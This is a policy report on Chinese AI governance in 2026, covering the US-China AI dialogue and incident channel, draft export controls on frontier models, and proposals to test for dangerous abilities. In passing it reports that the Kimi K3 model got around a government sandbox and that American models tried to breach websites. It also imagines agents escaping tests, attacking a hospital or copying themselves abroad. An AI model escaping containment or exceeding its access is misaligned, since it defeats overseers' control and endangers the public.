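On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. They discussed AI and trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, where he urged AI safeguards while President Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

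On 25 September, the White House announced a formal dialogue with China on AI, and China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. The two sides would exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither announcement mentions the pace of development or limits on training.

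The American and Chinese texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text to an "AI Dialogue". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. An American reference to "superintelligence" in these talks is therefore not evidence that China has agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people.

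On the American side, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda than the Chinese announcements, which mentioned only "risks and benefits". He said future talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release. These subjects are closely tied to catastrophic risk.

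He Lifeng and Bessent lead the China-US AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both are senior leaders with experience of making deals with each other. However, trade disputes could disrupt the talks, and either side could use cooperation on safety to bargain for lower tariffs or more chips.

### How an incident alert might work

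If an agent built by a Chinese company escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's computers, the company would first have to notice. China's cybersecurity rules may then require it to tell its provincial regulator within four hours. An official in Beijing would have to judge the incident serious enough to alert Washington, and someone in Washington would have to warn the hospital while the company tried to stop the agent.

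In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for an AI incident channel to work, both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also need a shared threshold for alerting each other and probably some dedicated technical staff. China has some of the domestic rules, but its emergency guide for generative AI was written largely with forbidden content in mind. Reports of a chatbot's repeated political errors would not help American institutions such as hospitals.

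Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government would probably be more willing to report an accident than an attack by its own hackers.

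By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a good channel would help only after something had gone wrong, and although the governments might use it to contain an escaped agent, they could not use it to recall an open-weight model.

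### The Shenzhen summit and the November session

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations.

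In its summary of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. Neither side put the agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, outsiders cannot tell which operations count as major, or whether a person must approve each strike or only the start of a campaign.

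The summit was separate from the AI dialogue due in November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were working out the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day, and neither government is known to have announced a result.

Expectations were low. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as US-China relations allow. He said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

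### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's government prefers to discuss AI rules in a larger group of countries. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology, especially with developing countries.

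Li's proposal was mainly about access to AI and coordination between governments. He did not suggest that the organisation inspect laboratories or halt training runs. The proposal addresses China Daily's objection to a group that excludes most countries, because countries without a frontier developer would have a say.

The same breadth makes it a poor place to negotiate a slowdown, because most of those countries have no frontier models to hold back and want more AI sooner. The United States is also unlikely to accept limits from such a body, since Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". In the September statements, Guo gave the central role to the United Nations, where the United States has a veto in the Security Council.

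### Would China slow down if others did?

People who favour a slowdown sometimes claim that China would restrain its laboratories if the United States restrained its own. This depends on whether Beijing would prefer a mutual pause to continuing its own work while the Americans paused, and whether it would trust the Americans to keep their word.

Let *B* be what China would gain by joining an American pause instead of continuing alone. It is the harm avoided minus the lead China gives up. Let *C* be what China would lose by pausing while the Americans secretly continued, and let *q* be the chance, in Beijing's view, that they keep their promise. China should then pause if:

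*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

Suppose *B*, Beijing's gain from a pause if the Americans comply, is 20, and *C*, its loss if they don't, is 40. If Beijing thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will comply, the expected gain is 16 and the expected loss is 8, so it should join. At 50 per cent, the gain is 10 and the loss is 20, so it should refuse. A Chinese government that wanted a mutual pause could therefore reject one that it couldn't verify. If *B* is negative, Beijing should refuse even a pause that it could fully verify.

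China's current behaviour does not settle whether *B* is positive, because the United States has not offered to stop. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the two countries could develop safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, concluded that Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Bessent gave this view some support by saying that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Washington had also tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips days before the summit.

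A pause starting on a fixed date would be especially unattractive to China because it would leave American models ahead while it lasted. A shared limit on dangerous abilities would be easier to accept, since Chinese developers could continue until they reached it. Beijing's response to a proposal for such a limit would be much better evidence of its intentions than its response to Amodei's proposal.

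The best precedent for Chinese restraint came in 2023, when Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, although ChatGPT was already available abroad. The delay was not part of a reciprocal slowdown. The leadership can evidently accept a delay, and fall further behind for a time, when it cares enough about the reason. But the rules mainly concerned public content, and companies could go on training models while they waited. The episode is evidence that China could restrain its laboratories, but not much evidence about whether China would do so to prevent a catastrophe.

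No known Chinese official statement makes the conditional offer. Xi's calls for coordination are consistent with such an offer, but also with a government that wants to share information while continuing AI development at full speed.

### Pauses, evaluators and verification

China most firmly rejects a system of AI rules designed by a few American companies or by any group that excludes China. State media also rejected the slowdown itself, but the foreign ministry has not formally ruled out a pause.

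| Subject | Offered or accepted | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | General support for safeguards and human control | Whether China would join a mutual pause, and on what terms |
| Outside evaluators | Security assessments and outside testing at home; an exchange of testing practices, by Bessent's account | Whether foreign experts could test a Chinese model before release |
| Verification | No specific proposal | How each country would check the other's training |
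| Incidents | A channel with the United States | What triggers an alert, and who must respond |
| Military AI | Human involvement in major military actions, by Bessent's account | What counts as major, and how to check compliance |

Reuters noted that China had not proposed the independent monitors that Anthropic wanted placed inside AI companies. A monitor inside a company could see a dangerous ability during training, while an assessor who comes in before a public launch may arrive months later. Chinese officials would also have to decide how independent such a monitor could be, since one appointed by the state might report honestly to Beijing and still not reassure Washington.

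To verify a pause, China and the United States would each need to know roughly where the other's advanced chips are and what they are used for. Chinese companies can produce some of this information, since Shanghai already collects it from firms that claim computing subsidies. Giving such records to Americans would be far harder for a government that reportedly took passports from DeepSeek employees to protect possible state secrets. American companies would also have to open their data centres in return. Sharing test methods would be easier to start with, because neither side would have to show the other an unreleased model.

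## Draft export controls and the first limits on model releases, July to December 2026

Beijing has done more to control which AI technology leaves China than to discuss limits with other governments. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft that would require an export licence for the core technology of China's most advanced models. Most of it is still a proposal, but exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with the commerce ministry since that day.

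### From the Manus order to Announcement 48

The state had already stopped one large transfer of AI technology. In December 2025, the American company Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. MOFCOM reviewed the deal, and the NDRC led a security review and ordered Meta to unwind the purchase in April 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, adds that officials were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

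The same report said MOFCOM had spent the past month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. According to people familiar with the talks, officials discussed limits on both closed and open models, restrictions on who could fund AI start-ups, and treating any leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Two of these people said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against China.

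In June, the United States had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after the company added safeguards.

Later that summer, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, got around the sandbox of the British government's AI Security Institute. Unlike American models in similar incidents, it did not try to breach other companies' websites. But the researchers said the test showed that K3 lacked cybersecurity controls, according to the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. The joint US–UK analysis of K3 also found its safeguards weak.

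In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned about American models. Chinese export controls cannot prevent an attack that uses an American model, so his warning supports better defences more directly than it supports Announcement 48.

Government departments had been preparing the draft since the first half of the year, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). So neither the K3 tests nor Chen's warning can have started the work, though the announcement of Mythos in April came early enough to have influenced it.

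### What the draft covers

MOFCOM would add 40 technologies to its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which it has revised regularly since 2001. In 2020 it added algorithms after President Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business. In July 2025 it added battery manufacturing. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) interprets that addition as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in the field.

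Of the 40 new entries, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Six of the AI entries ban exports and 17 require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table groups the AI entries using the list in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Many of these entries apply only above a technical threshold.

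| Subject | Export banned | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools | AI that writes and disguises malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", with exceptions |
| Agents | High-performance agents for highly sensitive settings, such as defence | Agents that plan tasks, use tools or work together |
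| Large models | None based on size or rank | Core technology of models above set thresholds |
| Synthetic media | Systems that verify content to counter risks from cross-border data transfers | Very accurate detectors; tools that hide information in images and video |
| Voice and language | None | Voiceprint recognition; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
| Hardware | None | Certain AI and memory chip designs; technology for clusters of over 10,000 AI processors |

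"Core data" and "important data" are legal categories for information that could harm national security or the public interest if it leaked. A model trained on such data could come under the controls even if the data never left China.

An exception applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the data used and has not substantially improved the ability to develop core technologies in its field. The company must also take security measures and keep the model from reproducing the data. If officials measured the share in tokens, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens could use up to 20 billion tokens of important data. A model that qualifies for the exception is still subject to the separate thresholds for size and rank.

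### Three models and the licence thresholds

A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, copies saved at key points during training, source code, architecture, and methods for training or running the model more efficiently.

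The Biden administration used the same figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a 2023 executive order, and California uses it in its law on frontier models. No released Chinese model had reached this threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk (2026), which relies on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the threshold.

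The parameter threshold covers more Chinese models because many use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. A common rule of thumb for the training computation *C* is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N*<sub>a</sub> × *D*

Here *N*<sub>a</sub> is the number of parameters active for each token, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an invented but plausible figure, training would take 6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, operations. Alibaba would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, but the model is well over the limit on parameters.

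| Condition | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No, by Epoch's estimates | No, by Epoch's estimates | No, by Epoch's estimates |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Yes, 2.4 trillion | No |
| World's top ten | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Depends on the ranking |
| Meets the test for a licence | Yes | Yes | Only if it ranks in the top ten |

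It is uncertain whether DeepSeek would need a licence because the draft names no ranking body. The rankings can measure general performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, training efficiency, safety performance or other qualities. ChinaTalk notes that a single narrow ranking might be enough to require a licence. Read literally, the draft could require one for an unusually safe model because of its safety score. A developer could avoid the parameter threshold by building a model with just under 2 trillion parameters, but a high ranking would still bring it under the controls.

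The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it does not cover the weights that Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek published for these model families in the summer, including K3's. Foreign users can keep the files they have. The developers could still need licences for what they have not published, such as training code. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to rush out new models before the final rules take effect.

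### How a model could leave China

How a company exports a model matters as much as the model's size. In its statement of 16 October, MOFCOM said that the core question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The table applies MOFCOM's answers to a hypothetical unpublished model with 3 trillion parameters, assuming that none of the bans applies.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
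|---|---|
| Sells online access through an API, website or app | No licence |
| Offers a lightweight version that runs on users' own devices | No licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to install | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Licence, which may be automatic |

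The draft exempts online access, which makes it much milder than the July talks suggested. The exemption also makes some sense for safety, because the developer keeps control of the model.

The automatic licence for open release is harder to defend on safety grounds. A company that gave its weights to one foreign bank could face an ordinary review, but MOFCOM says a company that published them for everyone, including criminals, could in most cases go ahead as soon as it filed. This fits the official support for open-weight models since DeepSeek's R1. An official might still use the filing to ask questions or delay a release, but MOFCOM has not explained how much checking an automatic licence would involve. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who said the practical meaning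 of MOFCOM's promise was unclear and warned that the new paperwork could delay or prevent deals in which foreign cloud companies host the best Chinese models.

### Registration and the wait for a final text

Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. MOFCOM can add other cases. Companies must also register exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. They must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

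The rule on foreign control would apply to a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. The NDRC used a security review to undo that deal, but once the catalogue is final, a similar sale could need an export licence beforehand. ChinaTalk concludes that a start-up could no longer escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its headquarters abroad.

Registration gives MOFCOM information but is not a licence. On 22 October the state-linked account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. The Business Times called this approval in its headline, but IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* says only that the companies had registered and had completed their open release and overseas licensing. They did so within six days of the announcement, which suggests that registration is not yet a serious obstacle.

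DeepSeek's registration does not show which entry applied to it. Its released models are below the thresholds for computation and parameters, so it may have registered because of a top-ten ranking, a different technology or caution.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but MOFCOM is not known to have published a final catalogue by early December. The law firm Akin wrote on 20 November that both the list of technologies and the scope of registration were unsettled. On 1 December another firm, Yulchon, still described the final scope as undecided in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026). The registration duty stays in force until MOFCOM's revised catalogue takes effect.

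MOFCOM moved faster on robots. UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026) reports that on 30 November the ministry explained separate export controls on certain robots, their parts and their software, which take effect on 29 December. The controls cover systems for training the AI in walking robots, but do not bring the proposed licences for large language models into force.

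### What companies changed

Several developers limited their models that autumn. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson reported these changes on 17 November and linked them to the proposed export ban, but cited no order to the companies.

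| Action | What the state required | What the company decided |
|---|---|---|
| Meta gives up Manus | The NDRC ordered it | Nothing |
| DeepSeek and MiniMax register | MOFCOM required registration for listed technologies | To publish models and license them abroad |
| Alibaba withholds its flagship's weights | No known order | To keep the weights private |
| Tencent and Moonshot reduce cyber functions | No known order | To release less capable versions |
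| Z.ai reviews GLM-5.3 before its August release | No known order | To test it and warn organisations about vulnerabilities |

Alibaba's decision may have been mainly commercial. The company had already kept Qwen3.7 closed months before the draft appeared. MOFCOM's draft offered automatic licences for open release, so it did not call for companies to withhold weights. But Alibaba had taken part in the private talks, where officials may have made requests that neither side has disclosed.

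The draft is a more likely influence on Tencent and Moonshot, because a model with weaker hacking skills is less likely to fall under the licence for vulnerability discovery or the ban on malicious code. The companies also had reason to worry about misuse. In October the American security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. In November Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

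If a developer removes material on cyberattacks from the training data, someone who downloads the model cannot restore the ability by switching off a filter, but a skilled user could train it back in. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called removing the material a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. Without published tests of the same model before and after the change, outsiders cannot tell how much Tencent and Moonshot reduced the danger.

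### Why Beijing wants the controls

MOFCOM gave safety as its first reason for the AI entries. It said that tools for writing malicious code could endanger national security and the common security of humanity if non-state groups obtained them, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. If the ban takes effect, Chinese companies will be legally barred from exporting a specific dangerous AI capability, which goes well beyond the general warnings in TC260's framework.

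The entry most relevant to the risk of mass death is in biomedicine. MOFCOM would ban exports of techniques for giving pathogens new abilities through genetic changes, known as gain-of-function work, and for growing microbes over repeated generations to direct how they change. It called this a matter of biosecurity and human health. None of the AI entries addresses whether a model could teach such techniques to a novice.

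MOFCOM also spoke of preventing technology from getting out of control (*shikong*, 失控) and spreading improperly, in a passage that covered AI, biomedicine and solar technology together. Since solar technology raises no concern about escaping human control, the phrase there probably refers to China losing control over who has the technology.

The desire to protect trade secrets explains the thresholds for large models better than concern about dangerous models does. A place in the top ten shows how competitive a model is, not how dangerous it is. MOFCOM also promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but a model that could help make a pathogen would remain dangerous after competitors overtook it. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese analysts considered the revision necessary to protect national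 security and to keep core technologies in the country. Officials may not see these as separate aims. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

Other entries concern state security. Controls on sensitive training data, hidden messages in images and agents for defence systems could make espionage or attacks on the government harder. Voiceprint recognition and minority-language translation are also useful for surveillance, which may explain why officials put them on the list.

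Bargaining power is another motive. Catherine Thorbecke argues in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off its models, but is not doing so. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies that give China leverage, such as rare earth processing. MOFCOM denied that the revision was aimed at any country, but it promised easier exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so it clearly means to use access as a reward. The draft also appeared five weeks before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, though the timing is weaker evidence because the draft took months to prepare.

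Officials may have all these motives, but they explain different parts of the draft. The cyber and pathogen bans are good evidence that officials want to keep dangerous tools from foreign attackers. The rules on large models seem mainly intended to keep valuable technology in China and gain leverage. If they were mainly meant to prevent catastrophe, MOFCOM would have more reason to test models for dangerous abilities and to review open releases most strictly.

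### Training and use inside China

The draft does not limit how a Chinese company trains a model or uses it in China. A developer could train a model with ten times the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations without asking MOFCOM for permission, then run it internally or sell it to a Chinese bank. The developer would still have to file with the CAC before offering the model to the Chinese public as a chatbot.

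The export bans have the same limit. Chinese criminal law may punish someone who uses AI to attack a hospital, but MOFCOM would not stop a company from building the tool. A licence requirement would not help either if a model escaped during training and copied itself to a server abroad, because the company would not have decided to export anything.

In November an NDRC official said that China intended to build security measures into the development process, and the commission promised faster work on safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. Such standards could apply to training, before a model is ready to export, but they would prevent a catastrophe only if they specified which abilities to test for and when to stop.

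## Whether content controls would carry over to catastrophic risks

The most detailed published proposal for testing dangerous abilities would use the filing system that the CAC already runs for chatbots. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the CAC clear a frontier model only if its developer has tested it for dangerous abilities and has a written plan for acting on the results. Four of the six researchers work at Tsinghua, Fudan and Tongji universities in China. Other writers doubt that a system built to control speech would work for this purpose, or that Beijing would want to use it this way.

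### New tests in the filing system

A frontier safety policy is a written set of if-then promises. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, it will add specific safeguards before releasing the model. The policy would set several such thresholds above the current model's abilities. The developer would also run a fixed set of tests on each new frontier model, perhaps the Shanghai AI Laboratory's, and report the results.

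This would take little new law. Companies that file a chatbot already submit documents and a safety assessment, so the plan could be added to the documents and the new tests to the assessment. Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, agrees that regulators would need only new standards defining what triggers a review and what evidence a developer must file. Miles Kodama, one of the paper's co-authors, argues in a personal post, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, that if the Party can make companies test for 31 content risks, it can make them test whether a model helps people build biological weapons.

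The best reply is that Beijing has had this power since 2023 and has not used it. Zhang and colleagues cite the sentence about self-replication and weapons in TC260's 2024 standard as a precedent, but the drafters of the 2025 national standard left it out instead of turning it into a test. Companies have also done little voluntarily. A Concordia AI survey that the paper cites found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Three Chinese companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety policies. None had done so by December 2025, though several Western signatories hadn't either.

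This argument depends on whether TC260 issues a compulsory test for a dangerous capability and whether failing it blocks a launch, both of which outsiders can check.

### Forbidden sentences and dangerous abilities

An assessor can read a sentence about Taiwan and tell whether it breaks the rules, but finding out whether a model would help someone make a weapon takes an experiment. In an uplift study, for example, researchers might give 50 novices ordinary search tools and a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon, then give another 50 the same task and tools plus the model. If five people in the first group succeed and 15 in the second, the model has raised the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent. Officials must then decide how much of an increase to allow.

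The Carnegie Endowment considers this kind of measurement immature in China and elsewhere. The CAC's experience with political questions is of little help, because knowing Party history doesn't qualify someone to judge a laboratory protocol.

But other parts of the state have started to build the skill. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model, which is a concern about dangerous abilities rather than forbidden content. Code is easier to test than biology, since an assessor can run it and see whether it works. The objection is therefore good evidence that the CAC could not do this alone today, but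 it may weaken within a few years, depending largely on whether skilled evaluators get access to models before release.

China Media Project argues that standards issued in the name of AI safety write the Party's information controls into technical rules. If so, adding tests for weapons risks to the filing system would also strengthen a censor, which would be a drawback even if the system worked for catastrophic risks.

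### Models that never reach the public

A test at filing comes too late for some dangers, because the Interim Measures exempt research and internal use. The proposal from Zhang and colleagues has part of the same problem, although they also suggest that developers test their models at set intervals and that computing providers watch for signs of an AI copying itself. But without outside inspectors, regulators would depend on what developers report about their unreleased models.

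Hogue-Spears expects the state to restrict who can use a powerful model rather than whether a company builds one. He predicts that government agencies and trusted institutions would test it first. Users who had given their real names would then get monitored online access, and the public would later get a weaker version. He finds "little evidence of a halt". The draft export controls fit this prediction, because they do not restrict training inside China. Such a system could keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, but it would help less if a model escaped during training.

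Rules on agents extend the filing approach only to products in use. According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents, Chinese regulators are to use filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors and key industries, while office and entertainment agents depend more on companies' self-assessment. Because this sorts agents by where people use them, a coding agent in an ordinary office could get the lighter treatment even if it was very good at breaking into other computers.

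A legal duty to test models during training would resolve most of this objection. China has no such duty so far, although its unfinished AI law could create one.

### The Party's own interest in control

Chinese leaders would not need to share Western ideas about AI to fear a model they could not switch off. Kodama argues that the Party should want cheap precautions because a global catastrophe would harm both the Chinese people and their rulers. He also notes that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and infers that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. He reads too much into the list, which also includes network data security incidents, most of which kill nobody.

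There is better evidence that concern is spreading among people close to power. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the experts behind the China AI Safety and Development Association are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and may have influenced Xi. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees more common ground between Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which relayed a Guardian report.

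Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution is more sceptical. Chan (2026) writes that fear of human extinction is not central to Chinese policymaking, and that the rules are generally aimed at political and social harms. Chinese companies have limited computing power and expect rapid AI self-improvement to be a long way off, and he says policymakers seem to agree. But he sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats, including cyberattacks, more seriously.

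The Party's habits of control may also lead it to focus on the wrong dangers. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials have become more relaxed about chatbots because each answer goes to one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions. Officials who judge risk by audience size could overlook an answer that teaches one person to make a pathogen capable of killing millions.

Chan's account fits poorly with TC260's statement in September 2026 that models had begun to improve themselves in an accelerating cycle. But that statement appeared in a preface by a technical committee, which is weak evidence of what the Politburo believes. The argument from self-interest depends on whether the leaders think the danger is close, and outsiders can't observe that directly.

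### The crackdown on internet platforms

The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is the best evidence that Beijing will accept large losses. Singer and Sheehan describe how the authorities stopped the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State entities also took board seats at some companies. These measures, along with the Alibaba fine and the near-destruction of private tutoring, hit some of the country's most successful businesses.

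The economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021, and many in the Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. China therefore seemed able to withstand stricter rules.

Venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. The crackdown also increased the Party's power over private companies, whereas stopping a frontier model would deprive the state of a technology it wants for itself. The earlier losses are therefore an imperfect guide to how much it would give up to reduce catastrophic risks.

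### Growth incentives and American competition

The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that the Chinese government's roles as policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator of AI conflict with one another. Local governments have strong reasons to favour growth. Liaoning province, for example, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

The central government can still overrule local governments. Early in 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon moved to restrict it in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. In this case Beijing restrained popular software partly because it might act against its users' wishes. However, the stated reason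 was data security, and the restrictions applied to the state's own offices, where Beijing gave up little by imposing them.

Competition with the United States is harder for the state to override. Chan asks why China would agree to slow down if it does not think a crisis is near and its companies are trying to catch up. The telecoms expert Ma Jihua told Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running" (*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Opinion outside the state media is less uniform. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found scepticism rather than outright rejection in Chinese technology and policy circles, much as in the United States.

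Rivalry with the United States is a much stronger argument against pausing AI development than against testing models. Hogue-Spears notes that Baidu launched Ernie Bot 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, so a company that prepares early may lose little time to a required test. Kodama writes that binding rules would make China's calls for international cooperation more believable. The rivalry would matter most if a leading Chinese model failed a test when an American competitor was about to release a better one.

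### Driver assistance after the Xiaomi crash

China has already restrained one fast-growing use of AI on physical safety grounds. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed on a highway and caught fire, killing three people. According to *China bans ‘smart, autonomous’ driving terms from car ads* (Reuters, in Free Malaysia Today, 2025), preliminary findings showed that the car hit a concrete pole at 97 kilometres an hour, seconds after the driver took over from the driver-assistance system.

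MIIT called in nearly 60 representatives of carmakers on 16 April and told them not to advertise driver assistance as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving", because the driver still has to watch the road. ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) reports that companies also needed approval before updating the systems in cars they had already sold, and could no longer test unfinished features on customers. newmobility.news' *China drastically tightens screws on autonomous driving* (2025) adds that remote parking and car-summoning functions were forbidden because a driver had to be inside.

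| Date | Step | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | MIIT publishes requirements for software updates | Before the crash |
| 16 April 2025 | MIIT meets the carmakers | 18 days |
| 2 July 2026 | MIIT announces a mandatory standard for driver assistance | 15 months |
| 1 January 2027 | That standard takes effect | 21 months |
| 1 July 2027 | A mandatory standard for more automated driving takes effect | 27 months |

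The February requirements, which EVMagz mentions, show that MIIT was already tightening its rules. The crash probably made it act faster and more strictly.

Orders for Xiaomi's SU7 fell by 55 per cent in April, to about 36,000, according to a Deutsche Bank note in Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025). This drop is a poor measure of the rules' effect, because customers were also reacting to the crash and to a dispute over how Xiaomi had marketed one version of the car. The rules' lasting drawback is slower development. Carmakers used to add features month by month after selling a car. Under the new standards, any update that affects automated control needs safety checks, including road tests, an industry official told City News Service in *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*.

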